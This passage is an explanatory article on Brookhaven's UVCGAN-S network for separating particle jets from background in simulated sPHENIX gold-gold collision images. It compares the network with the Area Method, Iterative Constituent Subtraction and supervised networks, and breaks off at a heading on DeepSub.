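# Brookhaven's self-learning method for separating particle jets from background in heavy-ion collisions

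## The task: finding a jet in a heavy-ion collision

On 13 November 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Upton, New York, announced a neural network that separates jets from background in images of heavy-ion collisions. A jet is a narrow spray of particles that forms when a collision knocks a quark or gluon out of a proton or neutron at high energy. The background, also called the underlying event, is all the energy in the detector that does not come from the jet. When two gold nuclei collide nearly head-on, there is so much background that a jet can be hard to find, let alone measure. The network, UVCGAN-S, takes an image of the energy in the detector and returns separate images of the background and the jet.

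Brookhaven National Laboratory's announcement, *Super Intelligence Method Learns on Its Own to Single Out Jet Signals* (2026), stresses that the method learns "on its own" and "without relying on prelabeled examples". Both phrases are accurate if read narrowly. The network trains on about 2.25 million images, which people choose and sort into three collections: jets alone, background alone, and the two together. The training data don't record which jet and which background belong to each combined image, so the network never sees the correct separation of a combined image, though it sees many examples of what separate jets and backgrounds should look like.

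"Super Intelligence" is the laboratory's current term for AI. The same release also uses the phrase "new AI approach", and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) applies the label to an unrelated superconducting chip. UVCGAN-S only splits collision images, so the term does not have its usual meaning of an intellect that surpasses the best human minds. The physicists call the method generative AI, meaning a network that produces new data (here, images) rather than a category or a single number.

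The work predates the announcement. Go (2025) presented an early version at the Quark Matter conference in Frankfurt in April 2025, in a poster on translating images between heavy-ion and proton-proton collisions. Go, Torbunov and colleagues (2025) posted the full paper, *Robust and Generalizable Background Subtraction on Images of Calorimeter Jets*, on 27 October 2025 and later revised it, changing some of the numbers. The paper has eleven authors, from Brookhaven, Columbia University and the University of Colorado. The release pictures five of them, all at Brookhaven: Yeonju Go, Dmitrii Torbunov, Jin Huang, Yihui Ren and Yi Huang. All but Torbunov also appear in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Streamlines Deluge of Data from Particle Collisions*, as members of a team that built a network to compress data from the same detector.

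By March 2026, a conference talk on behalf of the whole experiment, *sPHENIX novel use of generative AI for physics measurements* (2026), had included the method alongside a network that simulates collisions and another that reconstructs particle tracks. In lecture slides from July 2026, *Generative AI for High Energy Nuclear Physics*, Go (2026) described the training as a proof of principle. All the performance figures that the team has published come from simulated collisions, not recorded ones.

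### The collider, the detector and the plasma

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, ran at Brookhaven for about a quarter of a century. It began operating in 2000 and finished in February 2026. Its successor, the Electron-Ion Collider, will reuse key components, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Shapes the Design of the Electron-Ion Collider*. RHIC sent two beams in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light and steered them into each other, thousands of times a second. The beams could be anything from protons to heavy nuclei such as gold. In the gold-on-gold collisions that matter here, each colliding pair of protons or neutrons brings 200 GeV of energy. (One GeV, a gigaelectronvolt, is a little more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.)

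sPHENIX is a house-sized detector that surrounded one of RHIC's collision points. It has a gas-filled chamber for following the tracks of charged particles, but UVCGAN-S uses only the calorimeters, thick layers of material that stop particles and measure the energy they give up. An electromagnetic calorimeter catches mostly photons and electrons. Behind it, a hadronic calorimeter in two parts, inner and outer, catches particles made of quarks. Each calorimeter consists of a grid of cells, or towers, and the team adds up the energy of all the layers in each direction. The result is an ordinary picture in which a tower is a pixel and its energy is the brightness.

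RHIC will produce no more gold collisions, so its measurements can become more precise only through better analysis of existing data. This makes a new background-subtraction method more valuable than it would be if the collider could run for another year.

Physicists collide heavy ions to study the quark-gluon plasma. In ordinary matter, quarks and gluons stay bound inside protons and neutrons. A collision of two gold nuclei packs so much energy into so small a space that the protons and neutrons dissolve and their quarks and gluons move freely in a hot, dense drop. The early universe was in this state about a microsecond after the Big Bang. The drop at RHIC breaks up into thousands of ordinary particles after roughly 10⁻²³ seconds, too soon for anyone to aim a beam through it.

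Jets offer a way around this. The STAR Collaboration, named for another of RHIC's detectors, called them "self-generated tomographic probes" of the plasma in *A new approach to jet quenching measurements*. In a medical scan, a doctor learns about tissue from what happens to the rays that cross it. Jets play the role of those rays, but the collision itself produces them inside the target, and they have to cross some of the plasma to get out.

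### How a jet forms and how the plasma changes it

Early in the collision, before the plasma forms, a quark or gluon from one nucleus may strike one from the other nearly head-on. The two fly off sideways in roughly opposite directions. Neither can travel far alone, because the strong force, which binds quarks together, does not fade with distance as electricity and gravity do. The field behind an escaping quark stores more energy as it stretches, until that energy turns into new quarks and antiquarks. These combine in twos and threes to form composite particles called hadrons, which leave the collision "in a coordinated way, that is, as a jet", in the words of Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Maximal Entanglement Sheds New Light on Particle Creation*.

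In a proton-proton collision the jet travels through almost empty space, but in a gold-gold collision it passes through the plasma, where the fast quark or gluon loses energy by scattering and radiating. The jet comes out weaker, with its remaining energy distributed differently among its particles. Physicists call this quenching and have looked for it since the first days of RHIC. The suppression of energetic particles is one of the two main pieces of evidence that the plasma exists, as Brookhaven National Laboratory explained in *Fresh, Direct Evidence for Tiny Drops of Quark-Gluon Plasma*.

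Physicists measure quenching by comparing jets that crossed the plasma with jets from proton-proton collisions, which did not. Suppose a jet that would have carried 30 GeV in empty space comes out with 25 GeV, a loss of 5 GeV. If the background subtraction leaves 5 GeV of background in the jet, the measured loss is zero, and if it removes 5 GeV too much, the measured loss doubles. Changes in a jet's internal structure are even more sensitive to background errors, because a few stray towers can alter its apparent width without much changing its total energy. These errors have long limited the precision of jet physics.

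### Measuring a jet: momentum, angles and radius

Physicists give the strength of a jet as its transverse momentum, pT, the part of its momentum at right angles to the beam. If the beam runs along the z axis, then

pT = √(px² + py²).

Physicists prefer sideways momentum to total momentum because the quarks and gluons inside the incoming nuclei already move along the beam, by amounts nobody knows for a given collision, but hardly move sideways. Large sideways momentum therefore has to come from a hard collision.

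Two angles fix a direction in the detector. The azimuth, φ, runs once round the beam, from 0 to 2π. For the other angle physicists replace θ, the ordinary angle to the beam, with pseudorapidity:

η = −ln tan(θ/2).

A particle that leaves at right angles to the beam has η = 0, and η grows without limit as the direction approaches the beam line. The images for UVCGAN-S cover −1.1 < η < 1.1, or about 37° to 143° from the beam. Go divides this region into 24 steps in η and 64 in φ, which gives 1,536 towers. The image is the detector's cylinder unrolled into a flat rectangle, so its top and bottom edges (φ = 0 and φ = 2π) meet on the detector.

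The distance between two points on the rectangle is ΔR = √(Δη² + Δφ²). A jet's radius, R, is a distance of this kind that physicists choose rather than measure. A circle of radius 0.2 includes only the energy close to the jet's core and covers about 14 towers on this grid. A radius of 0.5, the largest in the team's tests, covers about 87.

The amount of background in those towers depends mostly on how directly the nuclei collide. A nearly head-on, or central, collision involves almost all of both nuclei, while a glancing one involves only their edges. Physicists can't directly observe the distance between the nuclei's centres, so they rank collisions by the activity they produce and quote a percentile, with "0–10%" meaning the most central tenth. Go estimates that a central gold-gold collision produces about a thousand times as many particles as a proton-proton collision. In the simulations,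 the towers together hold on the order of 1,000 GeV, compared with a few tens of GeV for a typical jet in these studies. The tests of UVCGAN-S use the most central 10% of collisions, which have the most background.

### Grouping towers into jets

Nothing in a calorimeter image marks where a jet begins and ends, so physicists need a rule. The standard one is the anti-kT algorithm, which Matteo Cacciari, Gavin Salam and Gregory Soyez published in 2008. It starts from a list of objects, here towers with their pT and position, and computes two kinds of number. For every pair of objects i and j there is

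d_ij = min(1/pT,i², 1/pT,j²) × ΔR_ij² / R²,

and for every single object there is

d_iB = 1/pT,i².

The algorithm then picks the smallest number on the list. If that number belongs to a pair, the algorithm merges the two objects into one. If it belongs to a single object, that object is a finished jet and leaves the list. The algorithm repeats these steps until the list is empty.

For example, if R = 0.4, a strong tower of 10 GeV and a weak tower of 1 GeV at a distance of 0.2 have a pair number of (1/100) × (0.04/0.16) = 0.0025. If a second 1 GeV tower lies only 0.1 from the first weak one, the pair number of the two weak towers is 1 × (0.01/0.16) = 0.0625, which is 25 times larger. The first weak tower therefore joins the strong one first. The strong tower keeps absorbing towers within R but not beyond it, because there ΔR²/R² exceeds 1 and the pair number is larger than the strong tower's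 own number, 0.01. Jets therefore grow outward from their strongest point and end up nearly circular, which makes their area predictable.

The rule uses only energy and position, so a tower full of background inside the circle counts towards the jet just as a tower of jet fragments does. Since every object on the list ends up in some jet, the algorithm returns jets even for a collision with no hard scattering. Most of these are weak and drop out when the physicist sets a minimum pT, but a chance cluster of background energy can pass the cut and look like a real jet. Good subtraction has to remove both the excess energy in real jets and these fake jets.

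### The job, stated exactly

Number the towers from 1 to 1,536 and write x_i for the energy in tower i. Each x_i is a sum,

x_i = s_i + b_i,

where s_i came from the jet and b_i from the background. Given all the x_i, the job is to recover all the s_i. One can then run the anti-kT algorithm on the recovered image and measure the jet almost as if it had come from a proton-proton collision.

Stated this way, the problem has no unique solution, because there are 1,536 known numbers and 3,072 unknown ones. Any split that adds up correctly fits the data. The task is possible because jets and background tend to look different. A jet concentrates its energy around a core, while the background spreads over the whole image, with bumps and dips. A method has to get the missing information from regularities like these, whether a physicist writes them down as a formula or a network learns them from examples.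 Even a very good method will sometimes misclassify a weak tower at the edge of a jet, because a soft particle from the jet and one from the background can leave identical deposits.

In a real collision, a jet disturbs the plasma it crosses, and some of the plasma it drags along ends up near the jet. Whether the energy of that plasma belongs to s or to b is partly a matter of definition, which the equation does not show. This ambiguity does not arise in a simulation that generates the jet and the background separately and then adds them.

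Only a simulation can provide the right answer, because a calorimeter tower measures total energy without recording where each part came from, and nobody can repeat the same collision without the jet. Proton-proton collisions yield real jets with little background, and collisions without a strong jet yield real background, but neither provides the correct separation for a particular gold-gold image. Go and colleagues avoid supervised training, in which every input is paired with its correct answer, because real experiments cannot produce these pairs. Physicists can simulate them, but the simulated jets may not resemble the real, quenched ones.

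### Why weak, wide jets matter most

A strong, narrow jet stands well above the background, and most reasonable methods can measure it, but such jets are the least informative about the plasma. In the slides *UVCGAN-S*, Shuhang Li, one of the paper's authors, identifies jets of low pT and large R as the frontier for sPHENIX, because the plasma changes those most. For these jets, the background inside the circle approaches or exceeds the jet itself.

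Low pT matters partly because a given loss of energy is a larger share of a weak jet, and partly because quenching turns strong jets into weaker ones. An analysis that starts at high pT will tend to keep the jets that lost little energy and miss the ones that lost a lot. Large R matters because much of the energy that leaves the core of a jet reappears as soft particles at wider angles, outside a narrow circle. Physicists can follow where the energy went by measuring the same jets with several radii. Theorists use the way the measured quenching depends on pT, R and the jets' internal structure to determine how strongly the plasma scatters and slows a fast quark.

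Each of these choices makes the subtraction harder. Widening the circle's radius from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies its area and the average background inside it by 6.25, but most of the jet's energy was already inside the smaller circle. Lowering the pT shrinks the signal without reducing the background. A 20 GeV jet and a 60 GeV jet in the same spot have the same background fluctuations, so an error of a given size is three times as large relative to the weaker jet's pT.

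Physicists at RHIC have studied some of these jets using other methods. *STAR Data Reveal 'Splash' of the Quark-Gluon Plasma*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes how they first looked for collisions with an energetic photon and then reconstructed the jets on the opposite side. A photon does not interact through the strong force and crosses the plasma almost unaffected, so its momentum gives a fair estimate of the opposite jet's initial momentum. The physicists then used statistical methods to separate the faint signal of low-energy jets from a background of thousands of other particles. Such methods can correct a distribution over many collisions without identifying which energy in any one collision was background. UVCGAN-S is designed for the harder task of producing a separate jet image for every collision, from which a physicist could measure each jet's internal structure as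 well as its total momentum.

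## Subtracting an average background

Two methods of subtracting heavy-ion background that long predate the use of neural networks for this task serve as benchmarks for UVCGAN-S. In both, physicists measure the background away from the jet and assume that there is about as much underneath it. The Area Method subtracts this estimated background from a jet's total momentum, and Iterative Constituent Subtraction (ICS) subtracts it from individual towers.

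### The Area Method

Cacciari and Salam (2007), in *Pileup subtraction using jet areas*, proposed the Area Method mainly for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. About twenty proton-proton collisions can happen there at once, and the uninteresting ones add a diffuse layer of energy to the interesting one. Cacciari and Salam also tried the method on simulated lead-lead collisions, whose background is about ten times as dense.

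The first step is to estimate ρ, the background pT per unit area of the (η, φ) rectangle. The kT algorithm, a relative of anti-kT, merges weak objects first and therefore divides a diffuse background into many patches of similar size. Each patch's pT divided by its area is a local density, and ρ is the median of these densities. Patches that contain jets would pull up a mean, but they have less effect on the median. If five patches have densities of 66, 70, 72, 75 and 140 GeV per unit area, the median is 72 but the mean is about 85. The sPHENIX collaboration's version, described in *Underlying event fluctuations and jet background in Au+Au collisions* (2025), leaves out the two patches with the highest pT.

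Next comes the area A of the jet itself. An anti-kT jet covers roughly πR², but neighbouring jets can dent its edge, so it is safer to measure the area than to assume it. Before the clustering, the physicist adds a dense, even layer of imaginary particles called ghosts, with practically no momentum. The ghosts are too weak to affect the clustering, and the number that end up in a jet gives its area. The correction is then

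corrected pT = measured pT − ρ × A.

Subtracting an average background yields one number per jet. It does not determine which towers held the background, so it cannot correct the jet's internal structure. It also comes after clustering, when the background may already have moved some fragments from one jet to another. Li, Du and Cao (2024) point out in *Jet momentum reconstruction in the QGP background with machine learning* that even a perfect subtraction inside such a jet would not restore the jet that the algorithm would have found without background.

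### Iterative Constituent Subtraction

ICS corrects the towers first and clusters them afterwards. Berta, Masetti and colleagues (2019), in *Pileup and Underlying Event Mitigation with Iterative Constituent Subtraction*, start from the same kind of ρ but give each ghost a real share of the estimated background, equal to ρ times the small area that the ghost represents. Together the ghosts make up a smooth sheet that contains all the background expected in the event. The algorithm then cancels ghosts against towers. For every tower i and ghost k it computes

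D_ik = (pT,i)^α × ΔR_ik

and works through the pairs from the smallest D upwards. In each pair it subtracts the smaller pT from both members, so that one of them drops to zero. It ignores pairs that are farther apart than a maximum distance, ΔR_max.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each tower has one ghost and each ghost has 0.65 GeV. A tower with 0.90 GeV cancels its ghost and keeps 0.25 GeV. A tower's energy never goes below zero. A tower with 0.40 GeV drops to zero, and the 0.25 GeV left in its ghost can cancel energy in another tower nearby.

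The exponent α determines how strongly the algorithm favours weak towers. If α = 1, a 0.5 GeV tower 0.2 from a ghost has D = 0.1, while a 5 GeV tower 0.1 away has D = 0.5, so the ghost cancels against the weak tower first. This order makes sense as long as background particles are usually weaker than jet particles.

Without a maximum distance, the algorithm removes all the estimated background, but ghosts from regions with little background cancel energy in distant jets. Berta and colleagues found that this removed far too much from the jets in their simulations. With a short maximum distance, some ghosts have nothing within range to cancel, and background stays in the event. After each round, the algorithm therefore adds up the unused ghost pT, distributes it evenly over the event again and starts another round.

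Go and colleagues use two iterations, a maximum distance of 0.3 and α = 1. Berta and colleagues also chose two iterations and α = 1, but for jets with R = 0.4 they preferred distances of 0.2 in the first round and 0.1 in the second. They tested ICS only on simulated proton-proton collisions and recommended retuning it for each experiment's conditions, so a differently tuned ICS might be a stronger benchmark. The two versions may also differ in detail, since Go and colleagues trace theirs to a 2012 method for estimating the background iteratively and to the original, single-round constituent subtraction of 2014.

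### A worked example

The lecture slides by Go show simulated central collisions with a total tower energy of roughly 800 to 1,400 GeV. A collision with 1,000 GeV, all of it background, would average about 0.65 GeV in each of the 1,536 towers, or a density ρ of about 72 GeV per unit area. The 14 or so towers under a jet with R = 0.2 would then hold 9 GeV of background, and the 87 under a jet with R = 0.5 would hold 57 GeV.

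These numbers are rough but about the right size. *Jet Reconstruction in Heavy Ion Collisions* (Cacciari, Rojo and colleagues, 2010) puts the density in gold-gold collisions at RHIC at about 100 GeV per unit area. That figure is for the particles before any losses in a detector.

If the collision also contains a 20 GeV jet with R = 0.5, the anti-kT algorithm returns a jet of 77 GeV, and the Area Method subtracts 57 GeV to recover the correct value. The background under the jet would be about 45 GeV if the collision's total were 800 GeV, and about 80 GeV if it were 1,400 GeV. A single correction for all central collisions would often be wrong by more than half the jet's pT, so both methods estimate ρ separately for each collision.

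But 57 GeV is only what an average circle of this size contains. The particular 87 towers under the jet might hold 64 GeV, in which case the corrected jet has 27 GeV, or 50 GeV, in which case it has 13. In the notation of the previous section, the error is

δ = (sum of b_i inside the jet) − ρ × A.

If ρ is exact, δ averages to zero over many jets, but its spread does not shrink. Cacciari and Salam included this spread in their formula as a term that grows with the square root of the area, and their method relies on it being small compared with ρA. A fluctuation of 7 GeV is small compared with 57 GeV of background but large compared with a 20 GeV jet.

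### How much the real background fluctuates

The sPHENIX note measures these fluctuations in about a million real gold-gold collisions from 2024. In one analysis, the collaboration divided the calorimeters into rectangular windows of n towers, added up the energy in each window, and calculated how much the sums varied across the event.

If the towers fluctuated independently, high ones and low ones would partly cancel, and the spread of the sum would grow as √n. If they all rose and fell together, nothing would cancel and the spread would grow as n. The collaboration fitted the formula

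σ_n / σ_1 = n^k,

where σ_1 is the spread for a single tower and k, the correlation parameter, would be 0.5 for independent towers. In glancing collisions k came out close to 0.5. In central ones it was about 0.57, so neighbouring towers do tend to be high or low together. The formula fails for the largest windows, but leaving out the two largest sizes, which correspond to jets with R = 0.7 and 0.8, changes k by less than 1%.

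The difference between the exponents 0.50 and 0.57 matters more for wider jets. A window of 3 × 4 towers, about the area of a jet with R = 0.2, has a spread 4.1 times that of one tower. If the towers were independent, the factor would be 3.5, so the actual spread is 19% larger. For a window of 9 × 10 towers, about the area of a jet with R = 0.5, the factors are 13.0 and 9.5, and the spread is 37% larger.

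The collaboration also tested the subtraction directly, using random cones. It placed a circle of radius 0.4 at a random position in each event, added up the energy in the towers inside and subtracted the estimated background. Most circles contain no jet, so a perfect method would return a value close to zero nearly every time. In the most central 5% of collisions, the Area Method's average result was only 1.75 GeV from zero, but the standard deviation was 5.80 GeV.

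To find the source of this spread, the collaboration moved the towers of each event to random positions, which destroys any pattern among them but keeps their energies. The standard deviation fell from 5.80 to 4.77 GeV. Independent contributions to a spread add in squares, so the patterns account for roughly √(5.80² − 4.77²) = 3.3 GeV. The larger part comes from chance variation in how many particles land in the circle and how much energy each one has. A more accurate average can't reduce that part, because the number of particles in the circle can't be determined from measurements elsewhere in the detector.

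A rough extrapolation of the 5.80 GeV to other radii, using k = 0.57, gives about 2.6 GeV for R = 0.2 and 7.5 GeV for R = 0.5, or 13% and 37% of a 20 GeV jet.

The fluctuations also have a longer tail on the high side. Some of this tail comes from real hard collisions in the circle, but it persists after the towers are shuffled, so chance produces part of it. High fluctuations are a bigger problem than low ones because they can create fake jets. Weak jets are also far more common than strong ones, so high fluctuations push many of them into a pT range with few genuine jets.

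More careful averaging helps a little. The collaboration also tested what it calls the iterative method, which is not ICS. This method estimates the background separately in narrow strips of η and in each calorimeter layer, excluding the areas around likely jets. It then subtracts the result from the towers and repeats the estimate with a better list of jets. For the same random cones, its standard deviation was 5.52 GeV, about 5% below that of the Area Method.

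### Collective flow

Some of the patterns in the background have a known cause. Unless two nuclei meet exactly head-on, the region where they overlap has the shape of an almond. The pressure in the plasma falls off more steeply along the almond's short axis than along its long one, so more particles come out in the short direction. Physicists call this collective flow, and to a first approximation it makes the background depend on azimuth as

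b(φ) = b₀ × [1 + 2v₂ cos 2(φ − ψ)],

where b₀ is the average, ψ is the direction of the short axis and v₂ is the strength of the flow. The axis points in a different direction in every collision. Even in head-on collisions the protons and neutrons are not evenly distributed inside the nuclei, and the resulting lumps produce further waves, including one with three peaks around the beam instead of two.

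A single density ρ averages over all azimuths, so it is too low at the peaks of the wave and too high in the troughs. In the worked example, a v₂ of 0.03 would raise or lower the 57 GeV of background under a jet with R = 0.5 by about 3 GeV. The flow is weaker in central collisions, where the overlap is nearly round, but the background it modulates is larger.

The ALICE Collaboration's *Measurement of event background fluctuations for charged particle jet reconstruction* (2012) reports the background in random cones of radius 0.4 in the most central 10% of lead-lead collisions at the LHC. Cones more than 60° from the plane of the flow typically contained almost 5 GeV less background than the average estimate, and cones near the plane contained more. The average background in a cone was about 70 GeV, so the error was around 7%.

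This error remains when averaged over many jets at the same angle to the flow, whereas chance fluctuations cancel out. Physicists want to compare jets at different angles, because a jet along the almond's long axis crosses more plasma and should lose more energy. The Area Method subtracts too much from these jets, which makes their energy loss look larger than it is. ICS has the same problem if it starts from the same single ρ. The simulated backgrounds for UVCGAN-S include flow, so the team's tests of both methods also include it.

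One way to let ρ vary is to fit a wave in φ to the background of each collision, but the accuracy of the correction is then limited by the estimate of ψ, which comes from a finite number of particles. sPHENIX's iterative method can include such a fit, though the collaboration left it out of these tests. Another way, proposed by Cacciari and colleagues, is to estimate ρ from the neighbourhood of each jet. A small neighbourhood follows the local background more closely but contains fewer patches, which makes the median unreliable. They calculate that keeping this extra error below a tenth of the total spread requires an area of about 25R². For R = 0.2 that is 7% of the sPHENIX image, but for R = 0.5 it is 45%, so the estimate is hardly local.

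### Where the averages work well

These problems are mild for narrow jets. In the simulated tests by Go and colleagues, both conventional methods recovered more than 99% of true jets with R = 0.2, about as many as UVCGAN-S did. sPHENIX's *Measurement of dijet momentum balance in Au+Au collisions* (2025), the first heavy-ion measurement at RHIC to reconstruct jets from full calorimeter information, also uses fairly narrow jets, with R = 0.3.

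The methods also need no training. The Area Method uses only data from the collision being analyzed, so its estimate does not depend on whether a simulation resembles the real plasma. A physicist who doubts a result can check ρ and A by hand. Physicists can also use random cones in real data to measure how large the remaining errors are, and use that information to correct a distribution of many jets statistically, a procedure called unfolding.

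Another advantage of the Area Method for studying quenching is that it makes almost no assumptions about what a jet looks like. It applies the same correction to a quenched jet and an ordinary one if they have the same area and are in the same event. ICS is slightly less neutral because, with α = 1, it removes weak towers first and so may remove some of the soft particles that quenching produces.

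## Training a network on simulated jets with known answers

The Area Method and ICS measure the background away from the jet, but the jet also contains clues about how much background it holds. Background particles mostly have low momentum, while a jet usually has a few particles with high momentum. If two circles each contain 77 GeV, and one includes a 10 GeV particle while the other has only low-momentum particles, the first is more likely to contain a real jet. A rule that combines many such clues is hard to write down, so physicists can instead use supervised training, in which they simulate jets whose true pT they know and train a network to predict it.

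### Predicting a jet's momentum

Haake and Loizides (2018), in *Machine Learning based jet momentum reconstruction in heavy-ion collisions*, set the pattern for most later work. They simulated proton-proton collisions with PYTHIA, a standard program for ordinary jets, and added about 1,800 random charged particles to each, roughly as many as a central lead-lead collision at the LHC produces. Then they ran the anti-kT algorithm on the mixture with R = 0.4. A simulation records where every particle came from, so they could calculate the correct answer for each jet:

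true pT = measured pT × (summed pT of the jet's PYTHIA particles) / (summed pT of all the jet's particles).

For each jet, the network's inputs include the measured pT, the pT corrected by the Area Method, the number of particles, their mean and median pT, the pT of the ten hardest particles, and several measures of the jet's shape, such as its mass. The network is small, with three layers of 100, 100 and 50 nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero. A final node combines the last layer's outputs into the predicted pT. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the predictions closer to the true values.

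For jets with a true pT of 40 to 60 GeV, the spread of the errors was 7.8 GeV with the Area Method, 3.5 GeV with the network, and 4.2 GeV with linear regression, which takes a weighted sum of the same inputs as the network. Most of the improvement over the Area Method therefore came from the extra information about each jet, and only a little from the network's ability to combine that information in complicated ways.

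Mengel, Steffanic and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Methods Applied to Jet Background Subtraction*, worked out what such a network does with this information. They trained a similar network on simulated gold-gold and lead-lead collisions and then applied symbolic regression. This is a search that builds formulas from simple operations, mutates them over many generations, and favours short ones that reproduce the network's output. For both kinds of collision and every jet radius they tried, the best formula had the same form:

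corrected pT = measured pT − C₁ × (N − C₂),

where N is the number of particles in the jet. C₁ was close to the average pT of a background particle, and C₂ was close to the number of particles that the jet would have without background. The network had more or less learned to count the background particles and subtract an average amount for each.

Counting particles helps because much of the background fluctuation comes from variation in their number. Suppose background particles have 0.5 GeV on average and a circle usually contains 60 of them, or 30 GeV. One circle contains 70, with 35 GeV, plus a 20 GeV jet of 10 particles, for a total of 55 GeV. The Area Method subtracts 30 GeV and gives 25 GeV. The formula attributes 10 of the 80 particles to the jet, subtracts 70 × 0.5 = 35 GeV for the rest, and gives the correct 20 GeV. It also accounts for collective flow, which mainly changes how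 many particles land in the circle. The remaining error comes from differences in momentum among background particles.

In tests by Mengel and colleagues, the formula was about as accurate as the network for gold-gold collisions and for narrow jets. Both methods remained stable at jet momenta at least 10 GeV lower than the Area Method could reach. A follow-up, *Multiplicity Based Background Subtraction for Jets in Heavy Ion Collisions* (2024), recovered the same formula from a network with many of its connections removed. The formula is not directly useful for a calorimeter image because several particles can deposit energy in the same tower, and the image does not show how many there were.

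### A measurement with real collisions

In *Measurement of the radius dependence of charged-particle jet suppression in Pb-Pb collisions* (2023), the ALICE Collaboration applied the method of Haake and Loizides to lead-lead collisions recorded in 2015. It trained the network on PYTHIA jets and tested it by adding simulated jets to real collisions. The spread of the errors was about half that of the Area Method and did not depend on the jet's angle to the flow. This allowed the collaboration to measure jets with R = 0.6 down to 40 GeV in the most central 10% of collisions.

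The main result of such a measurement is the nuclear modification factor, R_AA, which is the number of jets at a given pT in heavy-ion collisions divided by the number expected if each nucleus were a collection of independent protons and neutrons. Without quenching, R_AA would be about 1. A value of 0.5 means half the expected jets are missing at that pT, mostly because they lost energy and now appear at a lower pT. Where both methods worked, the network and the Area Method gave R_AA values that agreed within their uncertainties.

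The jets in PYTHIA have not crossed any plasma, so the ALICE Collaboration repeated the analysis with several kinds of altered jets. Some samples contained only quark jets or only gluon jets, which tend to be wider and have more particles. In others, the collaboration made jet particles split off softer ones, or added soft particles to imitate plasma that the jet drags along. For jets with R = 0.6 below 50 GeV, this last change altered the number of jets by up to 22%, the largest single contribution to a combined uncertainty of 28%. For glancing collisions, where the network was no more accurate than the Area Method, the collaboration went back to that method to avoid these uncertainties.

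### Why quenched jets come out wrong

A network trained to minimize its average squared error learns to predict, for each set of inputs, the average true pT of the training jets with those inputs. Its predictions therefore depend on which jets are in the training set. For example, Stewart and Putschke (2024), in *Neural network biased corrections*, trained a network on jets of up to 60 GeV, and it never predicted more than 60 GeV. For jets just below that limit, its predictions were about 2.5 GeV too low on average.

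Quenching causes a less obvious mismatch. If the plasma in the counting example spreads the jet's 20 GeV among 12 particles instead of 10, the total is still 55 GeV, but there are now 82 particles. The formula therefore subtracts 36 GeV and returns 19 GeV, because the network treats two soft jet particles as background.

A small error in jet pT can cause a large error in R_AA because the number of jets falls steeply with pT. If it falls as 1/pT⁸, there are about a third fewer jets at 21 GeV than at 20. Measuring the 21 GeV jets as 20 GeV would therefore make R_AA about a third too low, and the plasma would seem to quench jets more strongly than it does. Mengel and colleagues cite measurements that suggest 0.5 to 1 extra particle per jet in heavy-ion collisions, and estimate the resulting error at 0.25 to 0.5 GeV. In this example, an error of 0.5 GeV would lower the jet count by almost a fifth.

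Stewart and Putschke measured the size of the problem in simulated central gold-gold collisions at RHIC's energy, without detector effects. They trained five networks on ordinary jets with R = 0.4. All five took the measured pT, the jet's area and the background density ρ as inputs. One used only these, and the other four added the jet's angularity (a momentum-weighted width), its number of particles, the pT of its ten hardest particles, or all of these. On ordinary jets of intermediate pT, the error spread was 4.3 GeV for the network with all the inputs and about 8 GeV for the Area Method.

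The researchers then needed millions of quenched jets, too many to produce with a full simulation of the expanding plasma. Instead, they simulated jets passing through uniform "bricks" of plasma 3.5 femtometres thick (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton). They chose this thickness because it biased the networks about as much as the full simulation did for a smaller sample of 31,000 jets. Finally, they made a complete measurement of R_AA, including the unfolding, as if the quenched jets were real data.

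The true R_AA was about 0.7. The Area Method and the network without extra inputs came close to this. The other four networks gave values that were too low. The network that used the number of particles had the largest error, about 47%, although Mengel and colleagues had identified that input as the source of the networks' accuracy. The network with angularity had the smallest error of the four, 18%. If a jet particle splits into two that stay close together, the number of particles rises but the angularity hardly changes.

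### Training on quenched jets instead

One remedy is to put quenched jets in the training set. Li and colleagues tried this for lead-lead collisions, with a network and inputs much like those of Haake and Loizides. They simulated the quenched jets with the Linear Boltzmann Transport model (LBT), which follows each fast quark or gluon through the plasma. LBT also follows the recoil particles that the jet knocks out of the plasma, and Li and colleagues counted these as part of the jet. Stewart and Putschke's simulation did not include recoil particles.

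The errors below are the predicted pT minus the true pT, for jets with R = 0.4 and a true pT of 20 to 140 GeV. Constituent subtraction is the single-round version of ICS.

| Method | Training jets | Test jets | Average error (GeV) | Spread (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Network | Ordinary | Quenched | −4.8 | 5.9 |
| Network | Ordinary | Quenched, no recoil | −1.9 | 2.8 |
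| Network | Quenched | Quenched | −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Network | Both | Quenched | −2.0 | 4.8 |
| Network | Quenched | Ordinary | +2.9 | 3.0 |
| Network | Both | Ordinary | +0.4 | 2.2 |
| Area Method | None | Quenched | −3.9 | 9.0 |
| Constituent subtraction | None | Quenched | +0.2 | 8.4 |

The network trained on ordinary jets underestimated quenched ones by 4.8 GeV on average. More than half of this error disappeared when Li and colleagues switched off the recoil, because recoil particles come from the plasma and look just like background. Haake and Loizides had earlier tested their network on jets from JEWEL, another program that simulates jets in the plasma, and found only a small bias. They had run JEWEL without recoil, which helps to explain the difference.

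Training on quenched jets removed most of the bias, and the network's R_AA agreed very well with the true value after unfolding. But the training and test jets came from the same simulation. The same network overestimated the pT of unquenched jets by 2.9 GeV because its training jets included recoil particles that unquenched jets lack. Real jets may well produce more or less recoil than LBT predicts, which would bias the network's estimates. Training on both kinds of jet reduces the worst errors, but it doesn't determine which mixture is right for real data.

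Unfolding does not automatically solve this problem. It relies on a response matrix, a table of how often a jet with a given true pT comes out at each corrected pT, which physicists fill using simulated jets. Stewart and Putschke used ordinary jets, so their matrix did not include the networks' errors on quenched jets. The ALICE Collaboration found that changing only the training jets made little difference to its results, and that the jets in the response matrix mattered much more. With the right jets in the matrix, unfolding might therefore correct the results of even a network trained on the wrong ones. But choosing the right jets requires knowing what quenching does to a jet, which is what the measurement is supposed to find out. When no assumption about quenching is clearly the most probable, Stewart and Putschke recommend publishing only a range of results, with no central value.

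### DeepSub: a whole image instead of one number

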